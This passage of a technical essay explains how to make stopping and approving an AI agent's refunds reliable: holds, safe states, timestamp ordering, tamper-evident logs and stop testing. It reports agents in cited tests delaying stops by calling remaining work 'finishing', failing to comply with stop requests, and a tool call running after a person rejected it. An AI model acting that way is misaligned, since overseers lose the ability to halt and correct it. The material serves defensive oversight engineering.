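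### Letting unrelated work continue

If one doubtful refund holds up the whole agent, every other customer waits too. Selective continuation avoids this by holding only the refund and the steps that depend on it. *Raven* (2026) runs an agent's plan as a graph of linked steps. It starts a step only after every step leading to it has finished, and it skips the steps that follow a failed one. In the shop, the confirmation email would wait for the refund while the agent answered another customer's question about delivery.

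*Agent-First Tool API* saves the complete refund request while it waits for a supervisor and later resumes from that copy, so the agent can't change the amount after approval. But the saved copy doesn't show whether another employee has refunded the customer in the meantime. *Right to History* reruns all its checks on an approved action, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the hold. A shop needs both the saved request and the repeated checks, since an approval can go out of date.

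Dependent steps need the same treatment. If the supervisor allows only $40, an email that the agent drafted during the wait still promises $80. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) identifies three kinds of work that an agent can safely do before it knows the outcome:

- reading or drafting, which changes nothing outside the pipeline
- writing to a record that the corrected version will overwrite
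- preparing an effect that stays in a queue until someone releases it

The email fits the last description, as long as it stays in the outbox until the software has compared it with the decision.

The risk is that the plan omits a dependency. *Neural Agent Compiler* (2026), a paper on scheduling agents' work, distinguishes hard dependencies from soft ones. A step can't run until its hard dependencies are complete. It can run before its soft dependencies are complete, but the missing information could change what it should do. Suppose the agent could also send a replacement for the lost parcel, and it has the address and the stock. A scheduler that tracks only hard dependencies would let the agent send the replacement before the supervisor decides on the refund. If the supervisor then approves the refund, the customer receives both the goods and the money.

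Dependencies can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a way to measure whether a handover note keeps a restriction in force, weakens it to a caveat or omits it. "Don't ship until the refund is decided" might become "a refund is under review", and the second agent might then ship the parcel. It's safer to store the hold as a field that the gate checks, so that the hold doesn't depend on an agent's summary.

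If a half-hour hold would delay 20 other customers, selective continuation saves them 10 hours of waiting in total by letting their work proceed. But if each job independently has a 1% chance of a missed dependency, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. That risk is easier to accept when an error would cause an unnecessary lookup than when it would send an unnecessary parcel.

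*TomasuLLM* (2026), a design that lets agents work ahead in isolated copies of their files, keeps a call in its normal order if the software can't track what the call reads or changes. The shop could use a similar rule and hold every effect for the same customer until the supervisor decides, while other customers' work continues. This would delay some harmless actions, but it would hold back the replacement parcel without anyone having to predict that conflict.

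A hold that lasts for hours also has to survive a restart. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested this in Deep Agents, a toolkit for building agents. A pending request survived when the software restarted with the same saved state, but disappeared when it restarted with an empty store. In the tests, a tool call also ran after a person had rejected it. The software had recorded the rejection only as a message, so the rejection took effect only on routes that checked for that message.

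### When a stop separates two linked effects

The EU's AI Act doesn't define "safe state". For the shop, it could mean a state that does no further harm if nothing changes until a person takes over. An immediate stop doesn't guarantee such a state.

Suppose the agent marks order 1042 as refunded and then sends the money. If the stop comes between the two steps, the customer hasn't received the money, but an employee who reads the record will think the shop has sent it. Sending the money first doesn't solve the problem, because a stop between the steps would then leave a refunded order that isn't marked as refunded, and someone may refund it again.

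A third status, "refund pending", helps because it tells the employee to check before doing anything. The shop can then decide in advance what to do at each point:

| When the stop arrives | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Before any change | Nothing |
| The order is pending and no payment request has left | Remove the pending status |
| The request has left but no answer has come back | Keep the status and ask the payment company |
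| The payment has gone through but the order is still pending | Mark the order as refunded |

Sato requires a similar plan. When a supervisor terminates a session, the controller must apply an ending that the company has defined for the order's current state. A stop function that only shuts down the process doesn't meet this requirement.

In *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a design for scientific agents, an ordinary message waits until the agent reaches a safe point, but a stop immediately interrupts the model, its sub-agents and any running tools. The supervisor wants an immediate stop if the refund hasn't left. If it has, she also needs something to finish the record.

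Finishing the record commits a change after the stop, so the shop has to define it as an exception. The exception should be narrow, because an agent could describe almost any remaining work as finishing, and some agents in Biyani and colleagues' tests delayed a stop on those grounds. It's safer to give the cleanup to a small separate program whose permission lets it update the status of order 1042 but not send money, so that the agent's permission can end immediately.

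The hardest case in the table is the unanswered payment request, because a second request may pay the customer twice. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tested a cautious way to handle such cases. The test shut down a program at three different points and checked whether a new program would continue the work:

| When the first program shut down | The new program continued |
|---|---|
| Before the change committed | 0 of 5 runs |
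| After the change committed but before the final record was saved | 0 of 5 runs |
| After the final record was saved | 5 of 5 runs |

In the middle row, the change had already happened, but the new program had no final record of it, so it waited for someone to reconcile the record with what had happened. This delays the remaining work but avoids acting on a guess.

### The limits of undoing an effect

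A compensating action is a new action meant to reverse the effects of an earlier one, such as removing the pending status from the order. A refund or an email that has already gone out is much harder to reverse.

Compensation can also cause harm. If the shop doesn't know whether the refund went through and charges the customer anyway, a customer who never received the refund loses $80. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) therefore puts compensation through the same checks as any other action with an outside effect. Its method also blocks repeating an action whose outcome is uncertain unless the receiving service guarantees that the repeat can't add a second effect, or the evidence rules out both an earlier effect and a harmful later one.

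HiveMQ counts an action as reversible only if its effect can be undone without a second operation and without a lasting consequence. By this test, the refund isn't reversible even if the customer agrees to pay it back, because the repayment is a second operation.

Few published designs can undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. That figure includes designs that only restore an agent's memory or reverse part of a workflow. Even fewer can undo a completed outside effect, such as a payment.

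The order of the steps can reduce how much the shop has to undo after a stop. Suppose the agent does the lookups and sets the pending status first, then pays, and sends the email last. A stop before the payment leaves only a status to remove. A stop between the payment and the email leaves a correct payment and an unsent email, which an employee can easily send.

### How agents pick up the work again

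A supervisor's answer may change the task instead of simply allowing it to continue. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well agents handle such changes on 165 web tasks, including shopping, maps and website administration. They interrupted the agents, usually at 60% of the length of an earlier run, with a message that added a missing detail, corrected a mistake or withdrew a requirement. None of the messages was a stop or an approval, so the results cover only agents that resume with new instructions.

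These are the approximate success rates when the message added a detail and the agent had up to 30 more actions:

| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% |

Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. The interruption changed each model's average number of actions by less than one, but Haiku wrote about 1,700 more tokens (the units of text that models process) per task.

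These rates don't measure how much damage the interruption did. The comparison runs never received the missing detail, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would have done with the full request from the start. Some of the tasks may have been too hard for the agents anyway. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In one task, a user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, and later gave a different starting point. An agent can acknowledge the change but leave the old starting point in the form, and then report times for the wrong route. In the shop, an agent could likewise reply that it understands the refund is now $40 but leave $80 in the payment form. The gate should therefore compare the amount in the request with the supervisor's decision and ignore what the agent says about the amount.

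### What needless pauses cost

A person can also interrupt work that would have gone well. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a small model, called a sentinel, that checks each action of a coding agent before the action runs. It can allow the action, send the agent back with advice, or pause for a person.

To create training examples, GPT-5.5 looked through recorded coding runs and marked actions that called for advice or a pause. Human reviewers then rejected 570 of its 2,252 proposed interventions (25%). In many of these cases, the agent had made a small mistake that it could recover from or was already correcting. In others, the proposed pause came before the agent needed any information from a person.

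GPT-5.5 could see what happened after each action, which a live monitor can't, and it still proposed many interventions that the reviewers considered unnecessary. The proposals were labels on old recordings and included advice as well as pauses, so the 25% isn't a false-alarm rate for live use. The reviewers focused on the proposed interventions, so the figure also doesn't measure how many necessary ones GPT-5.5 missed.

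The finished sentinel also ran live on 50 coding tasks. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of its 242 interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. The agent still solved more tasks with the sentinel than without it, 22 compared with 15, but it used about 50% more tokens.

Two other versions of the sentinel raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the interventions that were needed, and the agent solved only 17 tasks with one and 18 with the other. Zhao and colleagues explain that an agent can sometimes recognise mistaken advice and carry on, whereas a missed intervention lets the faulty action run.

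An agent can't ignore a mistaken hold on a refund in the same way, so the customer has to wait for the supervisor. If 100 refunds a day go to her and 25 of the holds are needless, she spends about 19 minutes reviewing those 25, at 45 seconds each. If each of those customers waits half an hour, they wait more than 12 hours in total. If their other requests continue in the meantime, a mistaken hold delays only the refund.

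## What can timestamps prove about which came first?

Suppose the gate's log puts the supervisor's stop at 10:00:07.200, and the payment company's record puts the $80 refund at 10:00:07.220. If those times are right, the refund committed after the stop, and the gate may have a fault. But the times come from different clocks. If each clock can be off by 20 milliseconds, the refund may have committed first, in which case the stop was too late.

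### Seven events and who should record them

The EU's logging duties don't specify which events a company has to record when it stops a system. These seven are enough to reconstruct most stops:

| Event | In the shop | Who should record the time |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The forged ticket arrives | The support inbox |
| Alert | The fraud warning reaches the supervisor | The program that shows the warning |
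| Decision | She presses Stop | The program behind the button |
| Stop sent | The order leaves for the gate | The program behind the button |
| Stop received | The gate begins to enforce the order | The gate |
| Last effect committed | The payment company accepts a refund | The payment company |
| First attempt refused | The gate turns away the next refund | The gate |

Each program records its own actions and the messages it receives. If the program behind the button also recorded the time of "stop received", it would have to estimate how long the message took to arrive.

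The commit time has to come from the service that accepted the effect. The payment company's record can show whether a refund request arrived and moved any money, which the refund tool's own log can't. The record's time is slightly later than the tool's, so it sets a latest possible time for the commit.

A workflow's own status doesn't reliably show whether an action has already happened. In *Testing Settlement Flags after Late Evidence and Process Restart*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) simulated share purchases and shut down the program at chosen points. In 224 inspections after a shutdown, the account already contained the purchase while the workflow's status was still "waiting", so anyone relying on the status would have concluded that no purchase had happened yet. The cases were synthetic and the shutdowns deliberate, so the number isn't a failure rate.

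The apparent order of events also depends on what the recorded times refer to. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion detection software reasons about time, distinguishes event time, when something happened according to the program that recorded it, from observation time, when the record reached the system that analyses it. If the shop's log collector stamps entries on arrival, a refund from 10:00:07 may appear as 10:00:09. A stop at 10:00:08 would then wrongly seem to have come before the refund.

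### When two clocks disagree

In the opening example, the stop happened between 10:00:07.180 and 10:00:07.220, and the refund between 10:00:07.200 and 10:00:07.240. These ranges overlap, so the timestamps can't prove which came first. The stop's recorded time would have to be more than 40 milliseconds before the refund's to prove that the stop came first. At exactly 40 milliseconds, the two events could still have happened at the same moment.

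In general, let *s* and *t* be the recorded times of two events, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the largest possible errors of the two clocks. The first event certainly came first only if its latest possible time is before the earliest possible time of the second:

*s* + *d*₁ < *t* − *d*₂, which is the same as *t* − *s* > *d*₁ + *d*₂

| Largest error of each clock | Gap that settles the order |
|---|---|
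| 1 millisecond | More than 2 milliseconds |
| 20 milliseconds | More than 40 milliseconds |
| 1 second | More than 2 seconds |
| 10 seconds | More than 20 seconds |

Rounding also adds error, even when the clock is accurate. If the payment company drops fractions of a second, a refund recorded at 10:00:07 may have happened at any time between 10:00:07 and 10:00:08.

The calculation is only as reliable as the error limits. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. Clocks on managed servers today are probably much more accurate, but a company has to check. With clocks 10 seconds off, timestamps couldn't prove the order of any two events in the refund example, because the whole run lasts 10 seconds. An attacker may also be able to shift a clock by interfering with the service that synchronises it.

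Using a single clock avoids most of the problem, because if it is three minutes slow, both timestamps are off by the same amount and the order of events stays the same. The clock must never jump backwards, though, and the log needs a rule for ordering events with equal times. In Khan's 1,000 random workflows, the effects scheduled before the approval request ran a median of about one millisecond ahead of it. He could order them because one program kept the whole log. Timestamps from two machines with clocks accurate to 20 milliseconds couldn't have shown which came first.

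### A clock rule from the stock exchange

Trading firms face the same problem, since an exchange may receive several thousand orders a second. The EU rule on their clocks, known as RTS 25, was the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017). A new regulation replaced it on 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*. The UK has its own version of RTS 25, which the FCA's *MiFID RTS 25* describes as part of UK law.

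The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025), the adopted text of the replacement, requires firms to synchronise their clocks with Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The permitted error depends on the business. Organisations that publish trade reports may be off by at most one millisecond. Exchanges where people agree trades by voice may be off by up to a second, partly because staff need time to enter a trade. For other exchanges, the limit depends on how fast their systems handle an order.

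Exchanges and the firms that trade on them must also document how their clocks trace back to UTC and review the arrangement at least once a year. They must be able to identify the exact point at which their system applies a timestamp, and show that this point stays the same. Moving it can change the recorded times even if the clock remains accurate. Suppose the refund tool stamps each refund just before it sends the request, and an update moves the stamp to just after the answer arrives. If the payment company takes 300 milliseconds to answer, every refund is now recorded 300 milliseconds later.

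The shop isn't subject to this regulation but can follow the same practice by using a common reference time, stating a maximum error, documenting the point at which timestamps are applied and checking the system every year. The accuracy it needs depends on the shortest gap between two events whose order it wants to prove. In the refund example, a stop reaches the gate at 10:00:06.5, 0.7 seconds before the refund request at 10:00:07.2. To prove that order with two equally accurate clocks, each clock's error must be less than 0.35 seconds. The one-second limit for voice trading would be too loose, but a 20-millisecond limit would be easily enough.

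### A rejection that came 512 milliseconds too late

In Khan's test without the gate, a message reached a web server 512 milliseconds before the rejection, and the record proves that order.

The effect was timed at the receiving end, as it should be. The server ran locally, so both times probably come from the same clock. Even if they came from two clocks that were each off by 20 milliseconds, the 512-millisecond gap would be far more than the 40 milliseconds needed. The message left the tool before it reached the server, so the true commit point was even earlier, which strengthens the conclusion.

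The size of the 512-millisecond gap means much less, because Khan wrote that delay into the test. The record shows that the effect came first in this one demonstration, but not how late a supervisor's rejection would be.

It is easier to prove that a stop came too late than that it came in time. A reliable timestamp showing that one effect happened before the stop is enough to show that the stop came too late for that effect. Showing that a stop worked requires establishing that no effect followed it, which no single timestamp can do.

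### Order without clocks

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order events on different machines without comparing their clocks. His definition uses only the order of events within each process (a running program) and the messages between processes. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in any of these cases:

- Both events belong to the same process, and *a* came first.
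- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
- There is a third event *c* with *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a* holds, the events are concurrent, meaning that no chain of messages fixes their order. They may still have happened at different times.

Suppose the gate itself sends the refund requests and receives the answers. The payment company accepts a refund and then sends its answer, and the gate records a stop after receiving that answer. By the second rule, the company sent the answer before the gate received it, so the refund came before the stop. This holds even if the payment company's clock is an hour wrong.

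If the gate records the stop while it is still waiting for the answer, the acceptance and the stop are concurrent. The shop can compare the two clocks, but it can't determine the order if the gap is too small. The shop should count such a refund as overshoot. The gate still worked correctly, because it released the refund before the stop reached it.

The gate can order its own actions by giving every release, stop, refusal and answer the next number from a single counter. If the stop is entry 8817 and the refusal is entry 8818, the stop came first, and no timestamp is needed to show it. The gate must check for a stop and assign the number in one indivisible operation, and the counter must keep its value across restarts.

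Numbers from different machines can't prove which event came first, because the machines' counters may run at different speeds. If the payment company numbers a refund 12 and the gate numbers a stop 15, the stop may still have come first. Lamport described counters that machines adjust whenever they exchange messages. With these, an event that happened before another always has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened first. Where effects leave through several services, each service needs its own fence and numbered log.

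Khan's wrapper also makes the order of two events certain, because a refund that goes through it can't happen before its release. If the gate's log is complete and contains no release after the stop, every refund that used the gate was released before the stop.

### A quiet log after a stop

A log that shows a stop order and no later effects doesn't prove that the stop worked, because the run may already have ended. If the supervisor presses Stop at 10:00:12, the refund and the email have already gone out, and no later effects are logged because the agent has nothing left to do. An entry for the end of the run, numbered by the same counter as the other entries, would show whether the run ended before the stop.

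The agent may also have been running but never attempted the next step, perhaps because the model independently classified the ticket as suspicious. The log would then look the same whether or not the gate worked.

A refused attempt rules out both explanations. If the gate refuses the refund after the stop, the run was still active and the tool tried to pay. Wu and Zhang (2026) make a similar point about records in general in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*. A missing payment record doesn't establish that somebody refused the payment, so the refusal needs its own record.

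The refusal has to include its reason, but the reason can still mislead. Khan's gate checks for a cancelled run before it checks for duplicates. If the agent repeats a completed refund after the run is cancelled, the gate records the stop as the reason for refusing it, even though it would have refused the duplicate anyway. Anyone reading the log should therefore look for an earlier release of the same refund before concluding that the stop prevented a payment.

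Another limit is that even complete logs may contain no refused attempts, because these occur only if something tries to act after the stop. An agent that obeys immediately makes none. The shop can then show that the gate received the stop and released nothing, but that stop provides no evidence that the gate would have refused a payment.

### An effect missing from the log

A log can also look clean because it is missing an effect. The refund tool may have crashed before writing its entry, or a second tool may have paid the customer without using the gate.

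Wu and Zhang's remedy is to declare in advance which records must exist, depending on what happens. In their example, a refused action needs four records: the request, the exact action proposed, the decision and the refusal. It needs no record of a result, because there is none. An action that goes ahead needs records of its status and final result, each with a deadline. A reviewer then judges the declared records complete, finds that something due is missing, or can't tell.

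A failed search is weak evidence. If the shop searches its log for a refund and finds none, the record may be in another file, or the shop may have deleted old entries. Before concluding that a record is missing, the reviewer needs reason to believe the search covered every place it could be. The record may also still be on its way, so the shop shouldn't count a payment report due at 10:10 as missing at 10:05.

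Late records are a particular problem for claims about a stop. Heinzl and Nissl point out that a late record that only adds facts can overturn a conclusion based on something being absent, but may not affect one based on something being present. "The gate refused the refund" is therefore safer than "No refund followed the stop", which becomes final only when no more relevant records can arrive. If the payment company guarantees that every refund appears in its list within ten minutes, a list from 10:20 is final for refunds accepted up to 10:10.

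Declared coverage that lists only the refund tool won't reveal a payment made by another route. Wu and Zhang also warn that complete records of one attempt don't cover every attempt at the same action. They illustrate their method with constructed cases and haven't tested it on a live system.

The shop can partly make up for this by comparing its log with the payment company's list. Every released refund should appear on the list or have a recorded failure, and every refund on the list should have a release number from the gate. A refund without a release number bypassed the gate. This comparison can find effects that nobody thought to declare, but only at services the shop thinks to check.

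### A log that someone has changed

Even if programs record events accurately, somebody may edit the log later. An employee who approved a bad refund, for example, has a motive to move the stop order up a few lines. Heinzl and Nissl examined 38 papers on detecting intrusions from computer records. In 28, the researchers trusted the recorded evidence or left tampering outside their scope, and none of the 38 specified which conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged.

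A hash chain makes many changes to a log visible. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody edits, removes or moves entry 8817, the hash stored in entry 8818 no longer matches the entry before it.

Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, built such a log for AI workflows and altered it in 2,000 trials by editing, deleting, inserting and reordering entries. The check detected every change, as expected from the design. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds and checking 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds, so the added time is hardly a reason to do without a chain.

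A hash chain can leave two kinds of tampering undetected that matter for a stop. Someone who controls the storage can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, which produces a consistent new chain. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the last entry is a refund that committed after the stop, deleting it breaks no links, so the deletion can't be detected from the chain unless someone has kept the latest hash elsewhere.

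Nakrani suggests sending the latest hash to an independent timestamping service. RFC 3161 is an internet standard for this. The shop sends only the hash, and the service returns a signed statement that contains the hash and the time. If the shop does this at 10:20, any later change to the entries up to that point will produce a hash that doesn't match the signed one. Changes made before 10:20 can't be detected this way, so a shop that sends a hash once a day has up to a day to alter each new entry undetected.

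The signed time shows that the record existed by then, not when the events in it happened. Liu and colleagues had a third party timestamp a hash of their test plan, programs and cases. This shows that the files had those contents by that time, but it can't show on its own that nobody had already run the tests. A company could also have an outside party timestamp two versions of its log and later present the more convenient one.

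A public append-only log makes that harder. A log that follows RFC 9162, an experimental internet specification, can prove mathematically that it contains a particular entry (an inclusion proof). It can also prove that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end (a consistency proof). If the shop has to submit every hash to one such log, others could find both versions.

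These proofs protect people only if somebody outside the shop keeps earlier copies and compares them. The log's operator may also accept an entry and promise to add it within a stated time, so a very recent entry may be missing. A log can preserve only what it receives, so if the gate records a refund as refused when it actually released it, the hash chain, the timestamp and the public log will all preserve the false entry. The payment company's record is the best check against that, because the shop doesn't control it.

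### A record for the refund

The times in the following record are illustrative. All clocks are accurate to 20 milliseconds. In run 301, the agent first marks order 1042 as "refund pending" and then tries to send the money. The table contains all the gate's entries for the run.

| Gate number | Time | Recorded by | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| | 10:00:00.000 | Support inbox | The forged ticket arrives |
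| | 10:00:03.000 | Warning program | The fraud alert reaches the supervisor |
| 8815 | 10:00:04.000 | Gate | Releases the change to "refund pending" |
| | 10:00:04.030 | Order database | The change commits |
| 8816 | 10:00:04.050 | Gate | Receives the database's confirmation |
| | 10:00:05.500 | Stop button program | The supervisor presses Stop for run 301 |
| | 10:00:05.520 | Stop button program | Sends the order to the gate |
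| 8817 | 10:00:06.500 | Gate | Receives the stop and begins to enforce it |
| 8818 | 10:00:07.200 | Gate | Refuses the $80 refund because of entry 8817 |
| | 10:20:00.000 | Payment company | Lists no refund for order 1042 |
| 8990 | 10:20:01.000 | Gate | Closes the record of run 301 |
| | 10:20:05.000 | Timestamping service | Signs the hash of entry 8990 |

The order of the important events doesn't depend on any clock. The database's confirmation reached the gate as entry 8816, so the change committed before the stop in entry 8817. The refusal in entry 8818 came after the stop. No earlier entry releases the same refund, so the gate wasn't blocking a repeat.

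The clocks are needed to measure durations. The gate began to enforce the stop 6.5 seconds after the forged ticket arrived, give or take 40 milliseconds. One effect, the change to "refund pending", committed during that time, so the overshoot was one effect.

If the log is honest, the shop can make this claim:

The gate released no effects from run 301 between receiving the stop (entry 8817) and closing the record (entry 8990). It had released one effect earlier, which committed before the stop. After the stop, the agent's tool requested the $80 refund, and the gate refused it because of the stop. The payment company accepted no refund for order 1042 up to 10:10.

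The last sentence covers events only up to 10:10 because the payment company's list can be ten minutes behind. It is also limited to effects that the gate released and to refunds for one order. To claim that run 301 changed nothing after the stop, the shop would have to show that the agent had no way around the gate.

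## How should a stop be tested before anyone relies on it?

The record of run 301 covers one stop, which reached the gate 0.7 seconds before the refund tool tried to pay. If the stop had arrived a second later, the tool would already have tried to pay. Before the shop relies on its stop button, it should test it by stopping many runs at different moments. It can do this in a copy of the pipeline, where a stand-in for the payment company records every request it accepts but moves no money.

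### A stop in every phase

The obvious test, issuing a stop at a random time during each run, rarely hits the short phases, because the chance of hitting a phase is proportional to its length. Suppose a run takes 10 seconds, and the refund request is on its way to the payment company for 30 milliseconds of that time. The chance that 300 random stops all miss that period is 0.997^300, or about 41%.

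Real stops don't arrive at random either. A fraud check that reads tool calls raises its alarm just as the refund is about to leave, so a phase that random stops rarely hit may be the one that matters most. It's better to choose the phase first and then a random moment within it:

| Phase | When to issue the stop | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model is writing | Halfway through its reply | A tool starts anyway |
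| A tool call is under way | After dispatch, before the payment | The tool pays in the background |
| Work is in a queue | Before the worker picks up the refund | The worker pays later |
| A sub-agent is running | After it has received the refund task | The sub-agent pays |
| The run is resuming after a crash | While the software restores its state | The refund goes out, perhaps twice |

Joshi also tests stops during an open approval request, a slow hook and the wait before a retry. He repeats the approval and hook tests thirty times each to catch races, where the result depends on which of two events comes first. To test crashes, he shuts the program down at fixed points before, during and after a tool call, then restarts it. The shop should also restart the software after a successful stop, because a leftover crash marker could make it resume the stopped work.

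To make the stop arrive reliably in each phase, he replaces the model with a program that gives prepared replies. The program can hold a reply open while the stop arrives, and it can request the refund in every run. But it can't show how a real model reacts to a written stop, so a pipeline that depends on the model obeying one needs further tests with that model.

Those tests also need to stop agents at points throughout the task. On Terminal-Bench, Biyani and colleagues found that Qwen failed to comply with 21.6% of signed requests in the first tenth of the recording but only 2.9% in the last tenth. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's failures rose from 1.6% in the first tenth to 6.1% in the last. A test that stopped agents only near the end would have made Qwen look much safer than it was and DeepSeek look more dangerous.

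### Measure the slowest stop

For each run, the shop should record the phase, the stop latency and the overshoot. An automated test usually starts timing at the stop order, so it measures only delivery and enforcement. The shop has to add the time for detection and decision.

The last late effect gives only a minimum for the latency. If the agent sends a refund every ten seconds, the pipeline could stay open for nine seconds after a stop without anything going through. A test tool that attempts a harmless effect every 10 milliseconds shows much more precisely when refusals begin. Joshi uses sequence numbers to decide which attempts came after the stop, because a timestamp test can count an event from the same millisecond as late.

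The test must also run long enough to catch delayed effects. A test that ended five seconds after the stop would have missed the side effect of his 30-second command. If the pipeline retries failed refunds after ten minutes, the test has to run for longer than that or move the test system's clock forward. A stop can also start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent.

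An average can hide the stops that do the most damage. Suppose 297 of 300 stops take 0.1 seconds and the other three take a minute. The average is only 0.7 seconds, but if fifty agents each send a refund every ten seconds, each slow stop lets about 300 refunds through. The test report should give the longest latency and the largest overshoot for each phase, along with the averages.

### Would the refund have gone out anyway?

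Testing a stop requires control runs, which start the same way as the test runs but receive no stop. Munirathinam used a multi-step task so that work would always remain when the stop arrived, and included 20 control runs to check that the agents would otherwise finish it.

If only 60% of the control runs produce another refund, only about 180 of 300 clean stop runs are likely to have tested the stop. The runs that tested it are the ones with a refusal in the gate's log. With prepared replies, every control run should produce the refund, so a run that doesn't suggests a fault in the test.

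The choice of runs to count can change a result considerably. Khan gives an upper limit of 1.3% on the failure rate, based on DeepSeek's 300 clean runs through the gate. That limit is reasonable for the model and the gate together, but not for the gate alone, because DeepSeek never made the risky combination of calls.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a stop fails with probability *p*, independently in each trial. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

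(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

If a stop works in all 300 test runs, its true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to almost 1%. If the rate were above 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs would be less than 5%. By the same calculation, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of stops under the same conditions will take longer than the slowest of the 300.

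The bound is 1.4% for the 215 runs that tested Khan's gate. Dividing by all 1,200 runs would give 0.25%, which is much too favourable.

Each phase needs its own count of test stops. If all 300 stops came while the model was writing, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for that phase only. There were no test stops for queued work, so the data are consistent with any failure rate there. A 1% bound in all five phases takes 1,500 runs, 300 per phase.

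Establishing the low bounds takes a long time when each run must be watched for long. At ten minutes per run, 30,000 runs done one after another take 5,000 hours, or almost seven months. A hundred copies of the pipeline running in parallel could finish in about two days, provided they don't interfere with one another.

The trials must also be independent. Repeating an identical test 300 times on one machine may provide little more evidence than running it once. In Khan's crash test, an effect recurred on one machine but not on another, so testing only on the second could have missed it regardless of the number of repeats.

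Biyani and colleagues allow for this by treating all of a model's responses on one task as a group when calculating uncertainty ranges. But their method understates the uncertainty when there are no failures. For Grok's 300 plain-text tests on SWE-bench, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, because resampling clean results can't produce a failure. The upper bound would be 1% if the responses were independent, and about 6% if each of the 50 tasks counted as only one trial.

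A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. Rerunning the test until it passes and reporting only the batch with no failures would be misleading. If engineers find the cause and fix it, the trial count restarts at zero, because the earlier runs tested different software.

### What formal verification adds

Even 30,000 tests try only some of the orders in which requests, approvals and stops can arrive. A model checker can try them all in a small mathematical model of the software. Khan used one on the rules of SoundGate, his gate:

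| Runs in the model | Effects per run | States checked | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 729 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 804,357 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 74,805,201 | 0 |

The largest search took about 29 minutes. A company may have hundreds of runs at once, so he also proved by induction that the rules hold for any number of runs and effects, and checked the proof with software.

Khan compared the model with the finished program over 12 million random operations, checking both the decision and the stored state after each one, and found no differences. By the 3/*n* rule, the program and the model disagree on fewer than about one in 4 million operations.

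That figure holds only if the operations are independent, but they came in 200,000 sequences of 60, and operations in one sequence share a history. Counting each sequence as one trial gives a more cautious bound of about one in 67,000 sequences. Both figures apply only to the mix of operations in the test, which a real shop's traffic won't match. For the smallest model, Khan tried all 20 possible operations from each of the 729 states instead of sampling, and again found no differences.

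He also planted five faults in the gate to check whether these comparisons could detect mistakes. The comparison over all 729 states caught four. The fifth matters only when a decision and a stop arrive at almost the same time. It was caught by a tool that runs two threads of the real program in every possible order. The shop can check its own stop test in a similar way by switching the gate off for a few runs. If the test still passes, it is faulty.

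The work also exposed two real defects. Random testing found the double release described earlier. Model checking found that when a supervisor rejected a refund that had already left, the gate recorded it as both released and rejected. The rejection couldn't have recalled the money, but an auditor reading the record might have thought it had prevented the payment. Another passage in the preprint names two different defects, one involving keys shared by several runs and one in how the gate clears old records, so there may be more than two in total.

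The proof assumes that every effect passes through the gate and that the person approving a refund is honest. It also assumes that the compiler, the operating system, the network software and the disk work correctly. Khan tested part of this by sending the running gate 180,000 malformed messages, none of which obtained a release.

The proof doesn't model time either. It shows that the gate blocks effects once it has processed a stop, but not that the stop arrives before the refund goes out. The shop therefore needs the timed tests even if the proof is correct.

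### Checklist or experiment?

Regulators may never require these tests. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance tests for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act to fall between checklists and experiments. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment.

One item on a checklist might be whether the system has a stop button that lets the overseer intervene. An auditor can check that in minutes, so even a small company can afford it. But a pipeline built on LangGraph could pass even if a worker thread still issues a cancelled refund. Langer and colleagues warn that using checklists can mean assuming compliance without ensuring that oversight is effective.

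In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether the overseers noticed bad outputs and stepped in when necessary. This requires specialists and often several studies. Each use may also need new studies, because results from hiring may not apply to medicine. There is also no agreed standard for how good an overseer has to be. Without testable standards, companies can't be sure they comply, and almost any design could count as compliant.

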